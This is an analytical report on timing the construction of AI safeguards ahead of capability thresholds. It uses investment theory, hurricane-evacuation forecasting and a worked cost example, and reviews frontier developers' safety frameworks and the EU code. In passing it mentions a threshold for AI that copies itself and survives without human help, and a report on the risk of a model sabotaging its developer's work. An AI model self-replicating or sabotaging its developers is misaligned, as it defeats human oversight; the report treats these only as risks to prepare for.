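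These effects can cancel out exactly. Bar-Ilan and colleagues show that if the interest rate is zero and the build time exceeds a threshold, uncertainty has no effect on when the company starts or how much it builds. In their example, the threshold is only about ten months.

A safeguard planner has stronger reasons to start early than the electricity company does. A shortage costs the company only 2.5 times as much as idle capacity, because it can buy power from its neighbours, while the planner's ratio in the running example is nine. When Bar-Ilan and colleagues doubled the shortage cost, the company with the eight-year build time started about ten months earlier. Uncertainty is a reason for the planner to start sooner whenever a late month does clearly more harm than an early one. If an early month does more harm, the margin becomes negative and uncertainty is a reason to wait.

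In other models, more uncertainty doesn't always mean an earlier start, even when the build time is long. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* reworks the 1996 model and finds that, with a long enough build time, rising uncertainty first encourages investment and then discourages it. *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (2014) solves a variant in which uncertainty delays investment by the same amount whatever the build time.

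Timing gets more complicated if the planner doesn't trust the probabilities. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, studied investors who assume the worst of the probabilities they consider plausible. When the payoff is a single lump sum, this caution makes them invest earlier. A build time also makes them invest earlier if they expect the payoff to grow. But caution and a build time together can make them invest later. In Delaney's example, an investor with neither would pay 100 for a project once it was worth 235. Strong caution alone lowers that threshold to 116, but strong caution with an eight-year build time raises it to 257.

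The reversal happens because the cautious investor expects the payoff to shrink during construction. A safeguard planner's worst case is usually that models improve faster than expected, which is a reason to start earlier. If the planner mainly fears that the finished safeguard won't work on future models, Delaney's result applies more directly, and a cautious planner has reason to wait.

### Ord on early and late work

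The philosopher Toby Ord made a broader argument about timing in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which compares work done now with the same amount of work done years later. He expected work on existential risks, which are those that could destroy humanity's future, to take decades.

Ord's main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety could discover that another risk mattered more, that a different part of AI was the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. The closer a threat gets, the easier it is to see what will help. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

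He also gives four reasons to start early:

- Correcting a wrong direction helps more if it happens sooner, because less work follows the wrong path.
- Training people or improving an organisation pays off for longer.
- Early work can produce more workers and money later. Ord suggests that an hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work.
- Some work has to happen in sequence. A builder can't start on the tenth floor before finishing the ninth, however many people are available.

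Ord concludes that people should first set direction, build skills and recruit, and leave most of the direct work on specific risks until later. He allows some exceptions, such as early research to find out whether a risk is real. He is least sure about sequential work, because it isn't clear how many years ahead it needs to begin, though examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

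The argument depends heavily on how far away the threat is. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected an AI better than the best human researchers in 2027. If they are roughly right, it is too late to focus mostly on recruiting and training, and Ord's reasoning favours direct work.

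Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that people may be putting too little effort into scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered those scenarios relatively unlikely. Only work already under way will help if AI arrives soon, whereas people will have time to work on it later if it arrives late. The cost ratio accounts for part of this reasoning for a single safeguard. For a planner choosing between several safeguards, his argument suggests working first on the one that could be needed soonest, even if its most likely crossing date is later than the others'.

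### Hurricane evacuations

Officials who order hurricane evacuations face a similar choice with much more data. If they wait, they get a better forecast of where the storm will land, but people have less time to leave.

Kim and Bickel (2008), in *Roads or Radar*, list the errors in the official forecasts for Atlantic storms. About two-thirds of storms stay within a circle of this radius around the forecast position:

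| Time ahead | Radius |
|---|---|
| 120 hours | 326 nautical miles |
| 96 hours | 252 |
| 72 hours | 179 |
| 48 hours | 124 |
| 24 hours | 69 |
| 12 hours | 39 |

Waiting improves a hurricane forecast more than an AI forecast. Halving the lead time from 48 hours to 24 cuts the hurricane forecast's error by 44%. In the running example, halving the lead time from 12 months to six cuts the error in the crossing date by only 36%, and measurement problems can make that improvement smaller.

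Even with these improvements, a low tolerance for lateness leads to many false alarms. Eva Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008) modeled storm movement using historical tracks. Kim and Bickel report its finding that if officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms.

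Acting too early is usually less wasteful for a safeguard planner than for an evacuation official. An evacuation is wasted if the hurricane turns away. But if AI keeps improving, models will probably reach the threshold eventually, and a safeguard finished early will still be useful then unless its design is out of date.

Regnier also found that cutting the time needed for a decision from 72 hours to 48 would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs around each major population centre. Kim and Bickel treat this as a choice between investing in better roads, which let officials decide later, and paying for better forecasts. At each stage in their model, an official can ignore the storm, act, or pay a small amount to wait for more information. Developers could likewise ask whether another team would be more useful improving capability forecasts or shortening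 the time needed to build safeguards.

Better forecasts have measurable value. Molina and Rudik (2023) estimated that improvements in hurricane forecasting since 2007 have reduced the total cost of each hurricane by 18%, or billions of dollars. One year's average improvement saves more than $400,000 per county for each hurricane.

But the lead time can be longer than officials expect, because people don't leave as soon as they receive an order. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) uses a lag of about 18 hours between an order and large-scale movement, based on earlier research. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) uses smartphone tracking data from Hurricane Irma in September 2017. Where officials issued orders between 6 and 8 September, more people left the next day.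 Orders on 9 and 10 September had little effect. The paper recommends giving orders at least two days before landfall.

Even under a mandatory evacuation order, only about 58% of people left, compared with 33% where there was no order. Similarly, a decision to start safeguard work may not lead to immediate action. If it takes two months to approve a budget and hire staff, a six-month safeguard has an eight-month lead time, and the trigger in the running example rises from 11.3 points to 14.3.

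How quickly a forecast will improve matters as much as how accurate it is now. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on sending relief supplies before a disaster, recommends timing the dispatch by the whole curve of forecast accuracy over time. If accuracy improves sharply two days before landfall, waiting until then may be worthwhile, but if it improves slowly, the organisers might as well act sooner. The tutorial's curves are illustrations, not measurements. For AI, the error in the forecast date for crossing a capability threshold may level off or even rise near the threshold as benchmarks run out of hard tasks. In that case, waiting is worthwhile mostly while the threshold is still far away.

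The most serious problem with the comparison is that storm forecasters have many more past cases to learn from. The official forecast circles are based on the errors of recent seasons, and Regnier could draw on a long record of storm tracks. Forecasters make several predictions for each storm and find out within days how wrong they were. Officials can therefore check whether a 10% risk means about one miss in ten, but someone planning AI safeguards can't, because they see each capability threshold crossed only once.

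AI developers, unlike storms, can respond to forecasts. A company that expects to reach a capability threshold can delay a release or train a smaller model, and a company that fears falling behind a competitor can speed up. This gives safeguard planners the option of delaying the hazard, which evacuation officials don't have, but it also means that past data may be a poor guide to what developers do next.

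### Starting in stages

When each stage of a safeguard has its own trigger, the parts most worth starting early are those that take a long time to build, cost little to maintain and are useful with almost any model. The expensive, model-specific parts can wait for a better forecast.

Bar-Ilan and Strange studied two-stage projects in *A model of sequential investment* (1998). If a firm can pause between stages, build times are long, and future prices are very uncertain, the firm should begin the first stage at a lower price than it would require for the second. They call this "exploratory" investment because the firm may complete the first stage and then wait. Ord similarly recommends building general-purpose resources early because they remain useful if the threat turns out to be different.

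Suppose the safeguard in the running example has two stages of three months each. The first is groundwork, such as vetting staff, writing tests and building the software that the filters will run on. The second fits the safeguard to a particular model. Once finished, the groundwork costs $0.1 million a month to keep ready, and the model-specific part costs $0.9 million a month, mostly because new models may force a redesign. Each month the safeguard is late still costs $9 million.

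The groundwork must begin at least six months before the safeguard is needed (its lead time). Because it takes so little to maintain, the best risk of lateness to accept is only 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 1.1%, which sets its trigger at 15.4 points. On average, the planner starts it in month 8.6. The second stage has a lead time of three months and a best risk of 0.9/(0.9 + 9), or 9.1%. Its trigger is 6.7 points, which models should reach in month 17.3.

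Applying the error formula to four different plans gives these rough averages:

| Plan | Months early | Months late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the start date today (month 8.7) | 9.5 | 0.2 | $11.4 million |
| Start everything at 6 points, with no margin | 1.1 | 1.1 | $10.9 million |
| Start everything at 11.3 points | 5.4 | 0.1 | $6.3 million |
| Start in two stages, at 15.4 and 6.7 points | 3.7 | 0.05 | $4.8 million |

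The costs cover only being early or late, because building the safeguard costs the same under every plan. The two-stage plan's cost includes about $0.6 million to keep the groundwork ready while the planner waits. This plan costs about a quarter less than the single trigger and is less likely to be late, even though the model-specific work starts about a month and a half later.

Starting the work in two stages also helps somewhat if progress suddenly accelerates. If the pace doubles the day after the second stage starts, the chance of being late rises to about 40%, compared with nearly 60% for a planner who starts everything at 11.3 points. A 40% chance is still far above the tolerated risk, but any delay is likely to be shorter because the groundwork is complete.

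The two-stage plan saves money mostly because the groundwork is cheap to maintain. If each stage cost $0.5 million a month to keep ready, the plan would cost about $5.8 million and lose around two-thirds of its advantage over the single trigger. Real safeguards don't always divide so neatly into two stages. The protected buildings and special chips for SL5, for example, are slow to obtain and can serve many models, but they are expensive.

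The planner can sometimes start expensive groundwork without committing to its full cost. Designing a secure data centre and finding a site for it usually cost much less than building it. Completing those steps early shortens the remaining lead time, so the planner can wait for a better forecast before signing the construction contract.

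## How AI developers and regulators time safeguard work

AI developers publish frameworks that list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI largely use their own judgement to decide when to start building those safeguards. The European Union asks companies to forecast when they will reach the next level of risk, but it doesn't tie the start of safeguard work to that forecast.

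Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) still described it in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary safety rules that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

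| Framework | What brings in stronger safeguards | How often the company tests or reports | Stated margin | Forecast with uncertainty required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reaching the threshold or, for automated AI research, expecting to | Risk report every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses of much stronger models | None | No |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests | Regularly, with no fixed interval in the 2025 versions | Enough to last until the next test, with no size given | Not in the 2025 versions |
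| OpenAI | Tests suggesting that a model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level | Before major releases, with no fixed interval | None | No |
| EU code | Reaching a risk tier, or foreseeing that risk will soon be unacceptable | Full assessment before release, lighter tests at points the company chooses | Required, with no size given | Yes |

### The EU code asks for dates

Companies that sign the EU code have to define *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any their models have reached. They then estimate when one of their models will go beyond the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies have to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other developers.

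The code's safety margin has to allow for factors such as improvements made after the tests, tests that miss some of a model's ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. For example, a company that relied on METR's 2025 trend in task length would have to consider that the trend gave a date about 11 months too late at a forecast horizon of 19 months.

Companies only have to reassess their frameworks once a year unless something important changes, so the forecast can be old by the time anyone needs it. In the running example, reviewing yearly instead of quarterly nearly doubles the trigger.

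Companies also don't have to compare the forecast date with the time each safeguard takes to build. A company that expected to reach the next tier in nine months could postpone a safeguard that needs 12 months and still meet the forecasting requirement. It would have to act once it foresaw that the risk would soon be unacceptable, but by then it might be too late to finish the safeguard. Outsiders may not be able to spot the problem, since companies send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and can publish much less.

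### How Anthropic dropped its buffer

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was closer to a trigger than its current one. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that had just set off the warning would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. The buffer was deliberately larger than the fourfold interval between tests.

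In October 2024, Anthropic changed its testing interval from three months to six months' worth of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. It had found that testing every three months left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Anthropic also disclosed that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

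Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in the same update. It explained that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to determine how large the buffer should be, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. Instead, it would informally estimate how further scaling and research would change its test results. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

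The longer interval is easy to defend, because a rushed test can miss dangerous abilities. The reason for dropping the buffer is weaker. Uncertainty raises the trigger, so not knowing how large the buffer should be is a reason to make it generous.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Since July, a report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. The latest report can therefore be seven months out of date just before the next one is due. At METR's latest pace, task length would grow nearly fourfold in that time. Anthropic partly fills the gap by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks.

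### Early warnings and precursor tests

In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 it replaced these intervals with regular testing and an "alert threshold", a score at which a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests.

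An alert like this allows for the review interval but not the lead time. With quarterly tests in the running example, the alert would come at a gap of 6.5 points. Even if the planner started work then, a six-month safeguard would have about a 45% chance of being late. Google DeepMind may well set its alerts earlier than this minimum, but outsiders can't check. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the 2026 version for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

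Another way to get an early warning is to test for *precursor capabilities*, the simpler abilities a model would need before it could develop a dangerous one. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) proposed dividing each dangerous capability into a series of precursors, ordered by how close they are to that capability. Developers would share more information with governments as their models acquired each precursor.

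Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards, and in October 2024 it turned the threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached the checkpoint would prompt more testing and faster preparation of the next safeguards. The current policy has no similar checkpoint for automated research, although Anthropic writes that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

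A precursor gives useful warning only if it appears early enough. In the running example, the trigger for quarterly reviews is 15.8 points below the threshold, so models would have to reach the precursor at least that far below it. Nobody can know in advance how far below the threshold the precursor will appear, and a single new model might gain both the precursor and the dangerous capability.

METR (2025) offers a sample framework, based mainly on the EU code, that companies can copy freely. It includes a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers, where a company would forecast how much training compute a model will need to cross each threshold. This method suits developers better than outsiders because developers know how much compute they plan to use and when. The forecast would need regular updates to account for more efficient algorithms. If algorithms become three times as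 efficient in a year, a model can reach the same level with a third of the compute, and a forecast that ignored this would give too late a date.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic calls its safeguards against catastrophic misuse and theft of model weights AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The public record shows roughly how long they took:

- **September 2023:** Anthropic described ASL-3 in its first policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.
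- **15 October 2024:** Anthropic published its plans. Its teams were already building four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, filters that work while a model is answering, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found ways around the filters. Many of the planned security measures were already in place.
- **24 February 2025:** When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic announced a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.
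- **14 May 2025:** Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.
- **22 May 2025:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on.

Anthropic's February forecast included no date or number, and the model arrived 87 days later. The safeguards had taken at least seven months from the published plan, and longer if work began well before October. If Anthropic had waited for the forecast before starting, the safeguards would have been more than four months late. They were ready on time because Anthropic started work with only a vague idea of when it would need them.

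When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 together, it could rule out that Sonnet 4 had crossed the threshold, but not that Opus 4 had.

The change eight days earlier makes the seven months harder to interpret, because the original standard could have taken longer to meet. Anthropic's reason for the change, which may be right, was that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a few employees able to steal the weights would not greatly affect that threat.

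### OpenAI's warning about biology

OpenAI gave its first clear warning on 25 February 2025, in its safety report on deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Several tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold soon and was putting more effort into safeguards. In April it released o3 with a monitor that blocked dangerous biology requests.

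Preparation had therefore begun well before 18 June, when OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology. On 17 July, 29 days later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution.

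The release came less than five months after the February warning. OpenAI gave no date or probability in February or June, so nobody can score its forecasts the way Epoch AI scored AI Digest's survey.

### When a company can't rule out danger

Both companies switched on safeguards because they could no longer show that a model was safe without them. This is a sensible way to deal with measurement error, because a developer that waited for proof of danger could release several dangerous models while its researchers were still debating the tests.

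Anthropic has since done the same for automated research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but found a crossing increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every new model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

A rule for switching on safeguards works only if the safeguards already exist. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Under its framework, a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The safeguards were therefore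 already due when the test results came in, and they could have been ready only if OpenAI had started work on them earlier, based on a forecast.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the clearest case of a company acting on a forecast. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automation, and Anthropic can declare it met on expected progress alone, provided the trend seems likely to accelerate further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed over two weeks in the filings for its stock-market listing.

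On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that the company as a whole had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

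Acting on expected models makes sense because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In an August report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures in the private version of the report. The measurements were too uncertain to show whether an estimate that close to two was below the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

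Outsiders can't judge Anthropic's forecast because, as Zinner points out, the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The EU code's standard for forecasts would require it to give a range of dates and explain the uncertainty.

At least one of the safeguards planned for this threshold was ready, but only five weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical filters as effectively as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such workarounds. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. If the work had finished on the target date, it would have been more than seven weeks late.

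Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Planners can rely on such a pause less than they could under the 2023 policy. Anthropic now commits to delaying its models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, because competitors might carry on regardless. It may still choose to pause in other situations.

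### Do the margins cover the lead time?

Public records give two approximate lead times, both from Anthropic. Work on the ASL-3 safeguards took at least seven months, and work on finding ways around those safeguards' filters took about seven and a half.

To explain what it means by doubling the pace of progress, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and 81-fold at twice the pace. These rates are illustrative rather than measured, but they are enough for a rough check of the old sixfold buffer. Up to three months of the buffer could pass before the next test, leaving only the rest for building the safeguard.

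| Pace of progress | Time for sixfold growth | Time left after a three-month test interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ninefold a year | 9.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 81-fold a year | 4.9 months | 1.9 months |

At the normal pace, the buffer would have been just short of the seven months ASL-3 took, leaving no margin for forecast error. At twice that pace, which is roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026, the buffer would have been about five months too short. A buffer set in effective compute lasts less time as progress speeds up, while the safeguard may take just as long to build.

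Anthropic's current policy doesn't state a margin that can be tested, but the trigger formula gives the size of the margin it would need. The next table assumes a seven-month lead time and that a 10% risk of being late is acceptable. It uses scores on Epoch AI's index up to April 2026, when they were rising by 1.3 points a month with a volatility of 1.8. The last column shows the results if the pace doubles and the volatility stays the same.

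| When Anthropic reviews the gap | Trigger | Trigger at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 16 points | 25 points |
| Every 3 months | 22 points | 35 points |
| Every 6 months | 28 points | 45 points |

These gaps are large, since the record had taken 19 months to rise by 24 points. From April to November 2026 it rose by about 1.9 points a month, so the right trigger for 2026 is probably between the two columns. Anthropic is closer to the first row because it does extra analyses of new models, but a company that relied only on six-monthly reports would have to start work on a safeguard that takes seven months to build well over a year before it expected to need the safeguard.

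The test can't be completed for Google DeepMind or OpenAI because neither has published how long its safeguards take to build. OpenAI was already working on safeguards when it gave its warning, so the five months between warning and release don't show how long that work took. The EU code also leaves out this lead time, so even if a company gave the AI Office an excellent forecast of when it will reach the next risk tier, nobody could tell whether it had started safeguard work soon enough.
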